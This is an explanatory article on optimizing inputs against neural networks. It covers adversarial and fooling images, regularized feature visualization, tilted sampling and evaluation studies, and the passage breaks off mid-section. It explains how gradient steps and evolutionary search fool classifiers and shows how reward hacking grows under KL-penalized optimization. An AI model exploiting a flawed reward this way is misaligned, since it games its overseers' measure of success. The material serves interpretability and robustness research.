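# Telling real concepts from adversarial exploits when inputs are optimized against a model

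## Optimizing an input to raise a model's score

Optimizing an input means keeping a trained neural network fixed and changing its input to make some number it computes as large as possible. Training instead keeps the data fixed and changes the network's weights. Researchers optimize inputs to find out what a part of a network responds to, to generate pictures or text of a particular kind, to design proteins, and to make classifiers fail. The number they raise is the *score*, written s(x) for an input x. It can be a single neuron's activation, the probability a classifier assigns to "dog", a prediction of how much people will like an answer, or a predicted laboratory measurement.

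A "dog" probability is useful because, on ordinary photographs, it goes up when there is a dog in the picture. The *concept* is the property that a score tracks on ordinary inputs. Optimization picks an input from an enormous space of possibilities based only on its score, so the result can score high for "dog" without showing a dog.

The procedure itself is short. For every pixel value in an image, calculus gives the rate at which the score changes as that value alone rises. The list of all these rates is the *gradient* of the score with respect to the input, and backpropagation, the same calculation that training uses, yields the whole list in one backward pass. *Gradient ascent* then repeats a single step:

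x ← x + η·∇s(x)

Here ∇s(x) is the gradient and η is a small step size that the user picks by trial. The search usually starts from random noise or a real picture and stops when the score reaches a target or the steps run out. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) credits the idea to Erhan, Bengio and others, who named it *activation maximization*. It is called *feature visualization* when the aim is to picture what a unit responds to. The precursor was a neuroscience experiment of the 1950s, in which Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat one image after another until a cell in its visual cortex fired strongly in response to a bar of light at a certain angle.

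When applied to a neural network, this procedure alone tends to give poor results. Nguyen and colleagues started from noise and optimized it to raise the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a standard image classifier. The result was still noise, a fine speckle in which nobody would see a pepper, but CaffeNet labels it "bell pepper".

### Why small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain how speckle can raise a score. The score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If every value shifts by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, each shift adds a little to the score. The total rise is ε × m × n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights and n is the number of values.

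For example, a colour image 224 pixels square holds 150,528 values. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1 and the weights have an average size of 0.01. The smallest change an ordinary 8-bit file can record is 1/255, or about 0.0039. Shifting every value by that much, each in the direction that raises the score, adds 0.0039 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 5.9. If the score is the log-odds of "dog", that is enough to raise the probability of "dog" from 5% to 95%. Shifts of the same size in random directions mostly cancel, and typically change the score by about 0.015.

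Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Changing each pixel by 0.25, which leaves the digits easy to read, raised the error rate to 99%. The added pattern had no visible connection to the difference between a 3 and a 7. Deep networks are not linear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. One step along the sign of the gradient made a deeper network misread 89.4% of digits.

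Researchers disagree about whether high dimensionality causes adversarial inputs. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that they exist when the boundary between classes lies close to the data, whatever the dimension, and illustrates this with images that have only two degrees of freedom. The objection has some force, because extra pixels also carry extra ordinary signal, so the part of the score that comes from real features can grow along with the effect of the nudge. But Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found across many datasets and architectures that adversarial inputs get easier to construct as dimension rises, though they leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

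The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a condition that is perhaps more useful than either position. It compares the learned weights with those of a true linear classifier, and shows that adversarial inputs exist when the two point in clearly different directions. This is because a step along the learned weights raises the true score only in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors, so the true score rises half as fast as possible at 60 degrees and not at all at 90.

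### Concept or exploit

When a search returns an input with a very high score, the input either has the property that the score is assumed to track or is an *exploit*, meaning that it scores high without having that property. We can't tell which from the score alone, because it is high in both cases.

An *adversarial example* is an input optimized to make a model give a wrong or extreme output, often through changes people do not notice. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) finds no consistent definition in the literature and says much recent work has narrowed the term to small alterations of an input the model handled correctly. Goodfellow, who coined the term, rejects this narrower meaning in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). He argues that the change need not be small, and that errors should be judged against correct behaviour, which human perception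 only approximates, though it is the best approximation available. Nguyen and colleagues reserve the term for inputs found by a search that starts from a real picture, and call the pepper speckle a "rubbish" or "fooling" example.

Freiesleben (2020) points out in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that the same search can produce both honest answers and exploits. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and the applicant looks for the smallest change to their details that the model would accept. The search might return a salary 5,000 euros higher and one fewer debt, which is a fair explanation of the refusal. It might also return two more pets, which the applicant can simply invent on the form. For Freiesleben, an exploit differs from an explanation mainly in that the model's new answer is wrong. A classifier that was always right would therefore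 have no adversarial examples. If a search started from an image of a 3 and aimed for "9", it could only find a real 9 that looks like that 3.

This criterion needs a true answer, and Freiesleben concedes that many inputs have none, because experts disagree about them or because nothing like them occurs in the world. There is also no true answer for what a neuron in the middle of a network should respond to. A harder problem is that the researcher may have the wrong concept in mind. Nguyen and colleagues optimized images until a captioning network produced "A bird is sitting on a branch", and the images showed branches but no birds. When they erased the bird from a real photograph, the network's caption still mentioned a bird. The optimized images are exploits if judged as pictures of birds, but they are accurate evidence that the network had tied the caption to branches. According to one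 of the rival explanations that Freiesleben reviews, adversarial examples generally arise this way, because the network relies on patterns that predict the label in its data but that people do not use.

### Three ways to search

How likely a search is to return an exploit depends on what exactly it looks for. The *plain maximum* is the input with the highest s(x) of all. A *penalized maximum* is the highest point of s(x) − λR(x), where R is a *regularizer*, for instance a cost on pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours, and λ sets how much that cost counts. *Tilted sampling* gives up on a single best input. It starts from a *prior* p(x), a distribution over ordinary inputs, multiplies the probability of each input by exp(βs(x)), and draws samples from the result:

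t(x) = p(x)·exp(βs(x)) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and β sets the optimization pressure. At β = 0 the samples are ordinary. As β grows, high-scoring inputs make up a larger share of them.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how penalizing and tilting are related. A penalized maximum is the most probable point of a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)), so every regularizer amounts to a hand-designed prior. But in high dimensions, the most probable point can be quite unlike a typical sample. For example, if each of the 150,528 values in the image above is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the most probable image is a uniform grey with every value at zero, but almost every sample lies about 388 units away from it.

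Zhou and colleagues approximated tilted sampling for 100 features of a vision network, using an image generator as the prior. Four human raters who did not know the method scored how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared idea, from 1 to 4. The samples averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for an activation-maximization method. The panel was small, and clearer images are not necessarily more faithful to the network. Nguyen and colleagues had warned that a powerful prior can mislead, because what is visible in an image may come from the prior rather than the network under study.

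### Where the exponential comes from

The tilted distribution is the closest to the prior p among all distributions q with an average score of at least m. The *KL divergence*, KL(q‖p), measures how far q is from p. It is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) under q, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as q puts more weight where p has little.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the tilted distribution is the only solution, and the argument is brief. Write A(q) for the average score under q. Putting the formula for t into KL(q‖t) gives

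KL(q‖t) = KL(q‖p) − β·A(q) + log Z

KL divergence is never negative, so KL(q‖p) is at least β·A(q) − log Z. Any q that meets the target has A(q) ≥ m, so KL(q‖p) is at least βm − log Z. If we choose β so that t has an average score of exactly m, then KL(t‖p) equals this lower bound. No other q that meets the target can reach the bound, because that would require KL(q‖t) to be zero, which happens only when q equals t. Such a β exists for every target above the prior's average that tilting can reach, because the average score under t rises with β at a rate equal to the variance of the score under t.

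Maximizing A(q) − KL(q‖p)/β, the usual objective for fine-tuning a language model against a reward, gives the same distribution. The result predates language models, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through statistical physics, where the distribution is called the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and through control theory in the 2000s. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as Bayes's rule, with p as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

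### A flaw that the prior hides

Suppose an input is a number x between −10 and 10, with a standard normal prior, and its true worth is x. The model's score s(x) equals x everywhere except between 7.9 and 8.1, where it is wrongly 30. The prior assigns that interval a probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵, so someone testing the model on random draws from the prior would need about 900 trillion draws to expect one input in that interval.

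Without a penalty, the highest-scoring input is in the flaw, where the score reaches 30, compared with at most 10 outside it. Gradient ascent from x = 0 in steps of 0.1 also ends there, climbing the slope to x = 7.9 and stopping on the flat top. With a penalty, the result depends on λ. If R(x) = x²/2, which corresponds to a normal prior, the best input is x = 1, outside the flaw, when λ = 1, but lowering λ to 0.9 moves it to x = 7.9, inside the flaw.

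Tilted sampling behaves like this:

| β | Share of samples in the flaw | Average model score | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 in a billion | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.7% | 1.21 | 1.05 |
| 1.1 | 12% | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| 1.2 | 70% | 21 | 6.0 |
| 1.5 | over 99.9% | 30 | 8.0 |

Up to β = 0.9, fewer than one sample in 2,000 falls in the flawed strip, and someone who stopped there would conclude that the model was sound. At about β = 1.17, the bonus of exp(30β) offsets the strip's rarity. A prior can therefore hide an exploit until the optimization pressure passes a threshold, after which the exploit dominates the samples almost at once.

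*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives the threshold for a simplified case in which every output is either good or bad. If bad outputs have probability δ under the prior and the model scores them higher than good ones by a margin γ, they outweigh the good ones once β exceeds (1/γ)·log((1−δ)/δ). Because the threshold depends on δ only logarithmically, making bad outputs a million times rarer raises it by just 13.8/γ, which is less than half a unit of β when γ is 30. The model's average error on ordinary samples, however, shrinks in proportion to δ, so the model looks much better on a standard test.

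In the example with one number, the user does well only because the flaw happens to lie where inputs are worth about 8. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a case with five possible outputs, where the model overrates two that are rare and poor. As the optimization pressure rises, the average true reward climbs from 0.31 to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 while the model's score keeps rising, a pattern known as *reward hacking*. When Wahi moves the largest error to the most common output, which holds half of the prior's mass, the true reward falls from the start, so staying close to the prior doesn't protect against a mistake about ordinary inputs.

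A small KL divergence does not always mean little exploitation. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if scores are heavy-tailed under the prior, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, the average score can be made arbitrarily high with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Their construction gives scores above some level a total probability inversely proportional to that level. As the level rises, the gain in average score holds steady while the KL divergence falls toward zero. In that setting Z is infinite, so the tilted distribution does not exist. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true worth, and true worth has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises true worth without bound. Kwa and colleagues think that this independence probably fails in practice.

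### Five tests

Since the score cannot tell a concept from an exploit, the evidence has to come from somewhere else. Researchers have relied on five tests:

- People recognize the result: observers can see the concept in the optimized input.
- It predicts responses to ordinary inputs: someone who has studied the optimized input can tell which ordinary ones will score high.
- Other models agree: networks that had no part in the search also give the input a high score for the concept.
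- The network processes it as it processes ordinary inputs: the high score arises through the same internal units and pathways.
- An outside measurement confirms it: a laboratory experiment, or some other check that does not go through a model, finds the property itself.

Two of these have known weaknesses. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) describes altered images that also mislead people who see them only briefly, so human recognition can fail as a check. Agreement between models is an even weaker check, because models share mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues built adversarial digits against one network and showed them to another with different weights. The second network misclassified 40.9% of them, compared with about 1% of ordinary digits.

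## How feature visualization gets recognizable pictures from a classifier

Early activation maximization produced patterns that looked like parts of images rather than speckle. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) applied it to small networks trained on 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs. They started from random pixels and, after each gradient step, rescaled the image to the average overall magnitude of the training images, because larger pixel values alone could otherwise raise a unit's activation. Most of their nine random starts ended in roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because a unit three layers up could easily have many unrelated maxima. Each unit's pattern mostly excited that unit and few others.

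The larger classifiers of the next decade behaved differently. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, studied one network for handwritten digits and one for ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They searched mainly by simulated evolution, which needs no gradient. The program kept the best image for each class, altered one at random, and stored the result if it scored higher than the current best for any class. Within 200 generations, the digit network gave a median confidence of 99.99% to images that nobody would recognize as digits. The ImageNet network was harder to fool when each pixel evolved separately. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence was 21.59%, although images for 45 classes reached 99%.

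A second version of the experiment evolved small formulas that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to give smooth, symmetrical, repeating patterns. People had already used such formulas to breed pictures that both humans and the network recognized, but the search produced images that people could not name. Median confidence still rose to 88.11%, in a quarter as many generations as in the first version. Once told the label, people could often see a reason for it. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the search only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, not everything that makes up a baseball. When they erased some copies of a repeated element, the confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies were raising the score. These *fooling images* are exploits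 that contain a piece of the concept, and they show that smoothness alone does not make a picture recognizable.

Retraining did not solve the problem for digit classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues added a class for the fooling images and trained a new network, but evolution still produced new images that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

*DeepDream*, which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka published in 2015, raises the activations of a whole layer at once by maximizing the sum of their squares. The gradient of each square is twice the activation times the activation's own gradient, so units that already respond get the strongest push. If a cloud in a photograph weakly activates units that respond to dogs, each step makes the cloud more dog-like. DeepDream also introduced shifting the image randomly between steps and working at several scales, and later work kept both techniques.

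Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, combined such tricks into a method that gave clear pictures throughout GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from Google. They got better pictures by maximizing a class's raw score, which the network computes before converting scores to probabilities, than by maximizing its probability. The easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the other classes less likely. However, as Nguyen and colleagues point out in their 2019 survey, an image that maximizes the raw score for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the score for "impala" as well, so it may not show what distinguishes the two antelopes.

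### Why plain ascent produces fine noise

Without any regularizer, gradient ascent on GoogLeNet fills the image with fine, meaningless patterns. Olah and colleagues report that if the search runs long enough, some of what the neuron really detects tends to appear, but the noise dominates. Noise can raise the score because many tiny changes add up, but this does not explain why the noise is so fine. Olah and colleagues say they do not fully understand the reason, though they suspect that much of the noise comes from the way classifiers shrink images.

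A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. In a *strided* convolution, the filter skips positions, which makes the output smaller. If a filter is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel along a row falls inside two filter positions and the others fall inside one. In two dimensions, a pixel falls inside four, two or one. Backpropagation adds up one contribution for each filter position that covers a pixel, so the size of the gradient varies between neighbouring pixels in a checkerboard pattern. *Max pooling*, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, has a sharper effect because the gradient flows back only to that value and the others get zero. Each such layer adds its own grid pattern to the gradient, which gradient ascent adds to the image at every step.

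Some evidence supports this account. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) got clear pictures from early layers of an image generator with a simple version of the method. They needed heavy regularization only for deeper layers, where the gradient passes through many more convolutions. Erhan and colleagues' networks had no strides or pooling, though they were also much smaller. But checkerboard gradients cannot be the whole explanation, since evolution uses no gradient and still found static that the digit network classified as digits with near certainty.

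### Penalties on fine detail

The oldest remedies penalize fine detail. Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced *total variation* for this purpose in 2015. In its simplest form, it is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of 224 pixels that alternates between black (0) and white (1) has a total variation of 223, while a row with a single edge from black to white has a total variation of 1. The penalty therefore suppresses speckle very effectively, but it also works against real texture. A faint fur-like pattern that alternates by only 0.2 has a total variation of about 45, far more than the outline of the animal. If a neuron responds to fur, the penalty removes part of what the neuron responds to.

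A simpler penalty on the squared pixel values pulls the image slightly towards grey at each step. This blocks extreme colours but can also weaken real contrast. The penalty doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged, so it is the same for speckle and a smooth shape with the same pixel values.

Blurring the image slightly at each step, before adding the gradient, suppresses fine patterns without an explicit penalty. For example, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of half a pixel leaves about 29% of a stripe pattern that repeats every two pixels, and 98.8% of one that repeats every 20. If the gradient adds the same amount to both patterns at each step, the fine one levels off at 1.4 times that amount and the coarse one at about 82 times. Olah and colleagues note that blurring is equivalent to penalizing higher frequencies more heavily, and that it discourages edges as well as noise.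 A *bilateral filter*, which Tyka used in 2016, averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour. It preserves strong edges better but still blurs faint texture.

### Shifting, turning and resizing the image

*Transformation robustness* favors images that keep a high score when they move slightly. Before each gradient step, the program randomly shifts, rotates and resizes the image, so the search in effect raises the average score over many versions. If a pattern alternates between light and dark from pixel to pixel, a one-pixel shift swaps the two and tends to turn a pattern that raised the score into one that lowers it, while a broad shape hardly changes. The checkerboard in the gradient also stays fixed relative to the network as the image moves, so its errors fall on different parts of the image each time and partly cancel.

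Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. In an image 224 pixels wide, a rotation of 5 degrees moves the middle of each side by almost 10 pixels. The method therefore blocks patterns that depend on exact alignment, possibly including real ones. If a unit responds only to a line at one exact angle, or to a weave of one exact fineness, that pattern would probably come out blurred or not appear at all.

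None of these methods does much to control the overall layout of a picture. In the 2019 survey, images for "bell pepper" made with hand-designed regularizers show several pieces of pepper scattered across the frame. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations, and the pictures alone aren't enough to tell which is true. The network may have learned only local features such as shiny green skin, or adding another patch of skin may be easier for the search than coordinating thousands of pixels into one pepper.

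### Changing the speed of the search

Olah and colleagues' main technical contribution changes how the image is stored and keeps the score the same. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that repeat once across the frame to fine ones that repeat a hundred times. In photographs, a wave's strength is roughly proportional to 1/f, where f is its frequency. Olah and colleagues therefore stored each wave as a number z, set its strength in the image to z/f, and ran gradient ascent on the z values.

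Dividing z by the wave's frequency f slows the growth of fine waves in two ways. A change in z changes the image by only 1/f as much, and for the same reason the gradient with respect to z is only 1/f as large. Under plain gradient ascent, a wave that repeats 100 times across the frame therefore grows 10,000 times more slowly than one that repeats once, if the gradient with respect to the image is equally large for both. The method also changes the colour variables, replacing red, green and blue with combinations that vary independently in photographs.

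This technique is called *preconditioning*. It changes the path of the search but not the score of any image, so every maximum stays a maximum. A penalty, by contrast, lowers the score of noisy images and can change which image scores highest. Preconditioning can still affect the result, because a deep network has many local maxima and a different path can end at a different one. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a regularizer. The image kept improving as they ran exponentially more steps, so the search had not finished. Yet with all other regularizers switched off, preconditioning still seemed to reduce the noise. If the search stops early, the image may lack fine detail that the neuron responds to.

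### Generators and denoisers as priors

A *learned prior* replaces such rules of thumb with a model of what images look like. In 2016 Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and others trained a generator to turn a list of 4,096 numbers, a *code*, into a realistic picture. The codes came from a late layer of CaffeNet, and the generator learned to reconstruct the photograph that had produced each code. To visualize a neuron, they kept the generator and the classifier fixed and adjusted the code, using the gradient from the neuron back through the image. Changing the code alters many pixels together, so shapes stay coherent. The search can only reach images that the generator can produce, which can exclude speckle but also odd patterns that the classifier relies on. The pictures also lacked variety and resembled the nine photographs that activated each neuron most.

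A follow-up in the same year added a *denoiser*, a network that learns to remove noise from codes. The difference between its output and its input points towards more probable codes. Each step then has three parts:

h ← h + ε₁·∇log p(y|h) + ε₂·∇log p(h) + noise

Here h is the code and y is the class or neuron of interest. The first term moves h towards a stronger response from y. The second term, which the denoiser supplies, moves h towards realism, and the noise keeps the search from settling on one picture. With matching step sizes, this approximates sampling from a tilted distribution instead of climbing to a peak. Nguyen and colleagues fit the older methods into the same formula. Plain ascent, for example, sets ε₂ and the noise to zero, which amounts to treating all images as equally likely.

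One experiment in the survey tests how much of such a picture comes from the prior when the prior is a generator. It used a version of CaffeNet trained on photographs with their colour channels swapped. The visualizations came out in the wrong colours too, so the colours came from the classifier. The generator could also produce blurry and cut-up images when a classifier had been trained on such images. This is good evidence about colour and sharpness, but little evidence about whether the single, well-formed pepper in a picture reflects something in the classifier or only the generator's training.

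### From no regularization to real photographs

Olah and colleagues place all these methods on a spectrum. Plain ascent is at one end and produces adversarial examples. Penalties on fine detail come next, followed by transformation robustness and learned priors. At the other end, the researcher searches a dataset for the photographs that activate the neuron most, instead of optimizing an image.

Real photographs are easy to understand, but things that occur together in the world also occur together in photographs. If a unit responds to photographs of birds on branches, they do not show whether it responds to the bird or the branch. Optimization can separate the two, because nothing pushes it to draw a branch that does not raise the score. This advantage shrinks as the prior gets stronger, because a prior that has learned that birds sit on branches will add the branch even if the unit does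 not respond to it. It is therefore hardest to tell what came from the model and what came from the prior in the most realistic pictures.

Olah and colleagues used optimized images and real photographs together. Optimizing an image for one GoogLeNet unit produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. They then optimized several images at once, with an added term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one curved the other way, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to fur texture. The photographs that activated the unit supported this, and included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. The added term can also introduce unrelated details, including eyes, to make the images differ. For another unit, the same method produced cats, foxes and cars, which showed that a unit need not represent a single concept.

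### Fixing the strength of every wave

The 2017 method worked less well on later, deeper networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied it to a vision transformer, a newer type of classifier that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. The resulting images had far more energy in fine waves than photographs do, which the researchers had not seen with older networks. They suspect that slowing fine waves down is not enough in deep models, and that the noise eventually appears anyway.

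Their method, MACO, removes the choice by fixing each wave's *magnitude* (its strength) at the average over ImageNet and optimizing only its *phase* (the position of its crests). Optimization therefore cannot add energy to the fine waves. It can still change what matters most to a viewer, because experiments on perception had found that people recognize objects mostly by phase. However, MACO cannot fully draw anything with an unusual spectrum. A fine regular grid, for example, concentrates its energy in a few waves, while MACO must spread it over all of them. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a visualization may need to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal a spurious feature.

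"Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization" describes two tests of its method, MACO. In the first, six other classifiers were shown pictures made for 500 ImageNet classes. When the pictures came from one transformer, the classifiers chose the intended class 64% to 96% of the time with MACO, compared with 25% to 61% with the 2017 method. In the second, 174 people saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and judged which copy would excite a particular unit more. People who had first studied MACO pictures of the unit did significantly better than those who had studied pictures from the 2017 method, who did not differ significantly from people who had seen no pictures of the unit.

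MACO also applies random crops and noise at each step. When Fel and colleagues removed these, after first dropping a mask that hides unimportant areas, the class score rose from 5.05 to 11.7, and the pictures' distance from real photographs, measured by a standard metric called FID, grew from 208 to 325. So the pictures that people would prefer are far from the ones that the classifier scores highest. A regularizer lowers the score the search reaches, but these results don't show whether the lost part of the score came from noise or from a real feature.

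### Matching the features of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches a new image's activations to those of reference images instead of maximizing an activation. The references are either photographs of a class or the image patches that most excite a neuron. For each channel in a few layers of the network, the method sorts the activations at all positions in an image from lowest to highest. It then adjusts the new image until its sorted lists match the average lists of the references. Sorting discards position and keeps only how much of each feature is present. If fox ears normally excite a channel at 2% of positions, an image full of ears does not match, which prevents the repetition that earlier methods produce.

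An inner neuron that responds to animal ears may have reference images full of grass. To keep the grass out of the visualization, Görgün and colleagues multiply each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the neuron's response.

ResNet50, a widely used classifier, labeled the pictures made from it. CLIP, an OpenAI network that measures how well a caption fits an image, then labeled the same pictures. The table gives the share of pictures that each network assigned to the intended class.

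| Pictures | ResNet50 itself | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 Fourier method | 21% | 7% |
| MACO | 29% | 13% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 30% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% |
| Real photographs that ResNet50 labels correctly | 100% | 69% |

DeepInversion shows why the second column matters. This earlier method raises the class score while keeping feature statistics close to those of real images. ResNet50 recognizes all of its pictures but CLIP recognizes fewer than a third, which we would expect if many of them were at least partly exploits. The figures for MACO are hard to reconcile with those of Fel and colleagues, who found that other classifiers recognized 82% to 97% of the pictures MACO made from a related network. The two groups used different networks and settings, so such scores seem to depend heavily on the set-up.

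Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 people to describe pictures without telling them the class. The descriptions were clearly closer to the true label for VITAL's pictures than for those made by the other methods.

VITAL's design weakens these results. It copies features from photographs of the class, so it is not surprising that its pictures look like the class. In its basic form, its objective for a class picture does not include the class score. If a classifier's early layers detected the shape of a dog's legs but its final decision ignored them, VITAL would still draw the legs. Weighting features by their contribution reduces this risk, to the extent that the contribution estimates are right. On the 2017 spectrum, VITAL has moved a long way towards showing the dataset.

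### Optimizing at many resolutions

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, get natural-looking pictures without a generator or reference photographs. They score an image by the similarity between CLIP's representation of it and CLIP's representation of a caption, such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". They build the image as a sum of layers at many resolutions, from a single pixel stretched over the whole frame to the full 224 by 224, and optimize all the layers at once. At each of the 100 steps, they also shift the image by up to 56 pixels, add noise, and average the gradients of three CLIP models.

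Optimizing the pixels directly produced the usual adversarial patterns. Using shifts, noise and several models together added some structure, and adding the layers produced a coherent picture. Higher frequencies are weaker in the result, as they are in photographs, although the method doesn't require this. Fort and Whitaker say they lack a full theory of why this works. Part of the reason is probably the same as for the Fourier method. A broad patch of colour can grow through almost every layer, and one value in a coarse layer changes thousands of pixels together, while single-pixel speckle can grow only through the finest layer. The finest layer alone could still produce any image, so adversarial patterns remain possible, but the search finds other images first.

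Regularizers against noise don't remove every exploit. CLIP also responds to writing, so the search tended to spell out the caption inside the picture. The written word is smooth, legible and robust to small shifts, so these regularizers would not remove it. Fort and Whitaker suppressed it by subtracting the similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". They also found that some CLIP models made very poor generators for no obvious reason. Their evidence is mainly example pictures, without a systematic measurement of quality.

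### Sampling with a diffusion model

Zhou and colleagues argue that earlier methods fail in one of two ways. They say optimization with regularizers produces images that excite a feature strongly but look unnatural, while other methods produce natural images that represent the feature unfaithfully. If a researcher collects photographs that pass a threshold, many barely pass it, and a slightly different threshold can change the selection and the feature's apparent meaning. Methods that steer an image generator by adjusting its text prompt can only produce images that a prompt can specify, and many features can't be described well in words. The classification is a little rough. For example, it groups VITAL with activation maximization, although VITAL matches features instead of maximizing anything.

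Their alternative, EnergyDPS, draws approximate samples from the tilted distribution, with a *diffusion model* as the prior. Such a model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step EnergyDPS does the following:

1. The diffusion model predicts the finished image from the current noisy one.
2. The network under study computes the feature's activation on that prediction.
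3. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the activation with respect to the noisy image.
4. The program takes the ordinary denoising step and adds a small multiple of this gradient.

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a vision network that learned from images without labels. MACO was the activation-maximization method that scored lower in the human ratings described earlier. EnergyDPS also led on two automatic measures of image quality when they tuned all methods to similar activations, though on one measure its lead over a prompt-based method was negligible (6.78 to 6.75). Good-looking images score well on these measures, and a diffusion model produces such images whatever the feature is.

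In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues added a second pull towards a fixed caption and strengthened it step by step. The pictures changed markedly, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. They take this as a warning against mixing other goals into a visualization. It also means that very different images can activate the same feature about equally, so whatever else guides the search, including the diffusion model, determines which of them a person sees. Zhou and colleagues concede that a prior of natural images may miss evidence that the network uses but that does not look natural.

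Szokalski and Modrzejewski applied the same methods to an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model that works on a compressed version of the image. They compared single channels of one layer with features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a combination of a few features, ideally with one meaning each. The optimization produced only noise unless it started from a picture the model had generated with the feature artificially amplified. With that start, two of the single channels reached activations of 14.3 and 11.7, about three times their normal range, but the channels' pictures were mostly muddled. Many of the autoencoder's features gave clear pictures. One consistently produced diagonal strokes, and the dataset images that activated it had nothing obvious in common except a diagonal composition.

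The picture for another feature first looked like a murky crowd. With stronger random shifts, rotations and resizing, and a penalty that kept the compressed image's values in their usual range, it became a tangle of cables, which matched the feature's dataset images. Szokalski and Modrzejewski suggest that regularizers can help the search escape a meaningless maximum, and the match makes that plausible here. But they chose the settings that gave the better-looking picture by eye, which favours legible pictures whether or not they are faithful to the feature.

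## Whether feature visualizations show how a network sees ordinary images

A feature visualization that clearly shows dog fur is useful to a researcher if the unit it was optimized to activate also responds to dog fur in photographs. One way to test this is to show people a unit's visualizations and ask them to predict how the unit will respond to photographs.

### Predicting a unit's response

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed ten volunteers pairs of photographs and asked which one more strongly activated a given unit in GoogLeNet (Inception-V1). One photograph in each pair was among those that activate the unit most, and the other was among those that activate it least. Beside each pair were nine reference images that strongly activate the unit and nine that activate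 it very little. In some trials the references were optimized images made with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method, and in others they were photographs.

Volunteers chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized references and 92% with photographs. With no references, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 72% correct for optimized references and 91% for photographs. The gap narrowed to about 65% against 73% when people saw only one reference image. People with experience of such networks did no better than others, and units hand-picked for their clear pictures gave no significant advantage over random ones.

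Since 82% is far above chance, the optimized images carry information about ordinary responses. Reference photographs have an advantage in this task because they come from the same collection as the test images, so a volunteer can match their general appearance. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of such explanations is to predict responses to natural images. They also made the task as easy as possible by using photographs from the two extremes of activation, so both figures are best cases.

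Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task in which optimized images should do better if they really show which part of a photograph excites a unit, such as the bird rather than the branch. Crowd workers saw two copies of a photograph, each partly covered by a 90-by-90-pixel square, and had to choose the copy that excited the unit more. The square was placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Fel and colleagues later used this task to test MACO.

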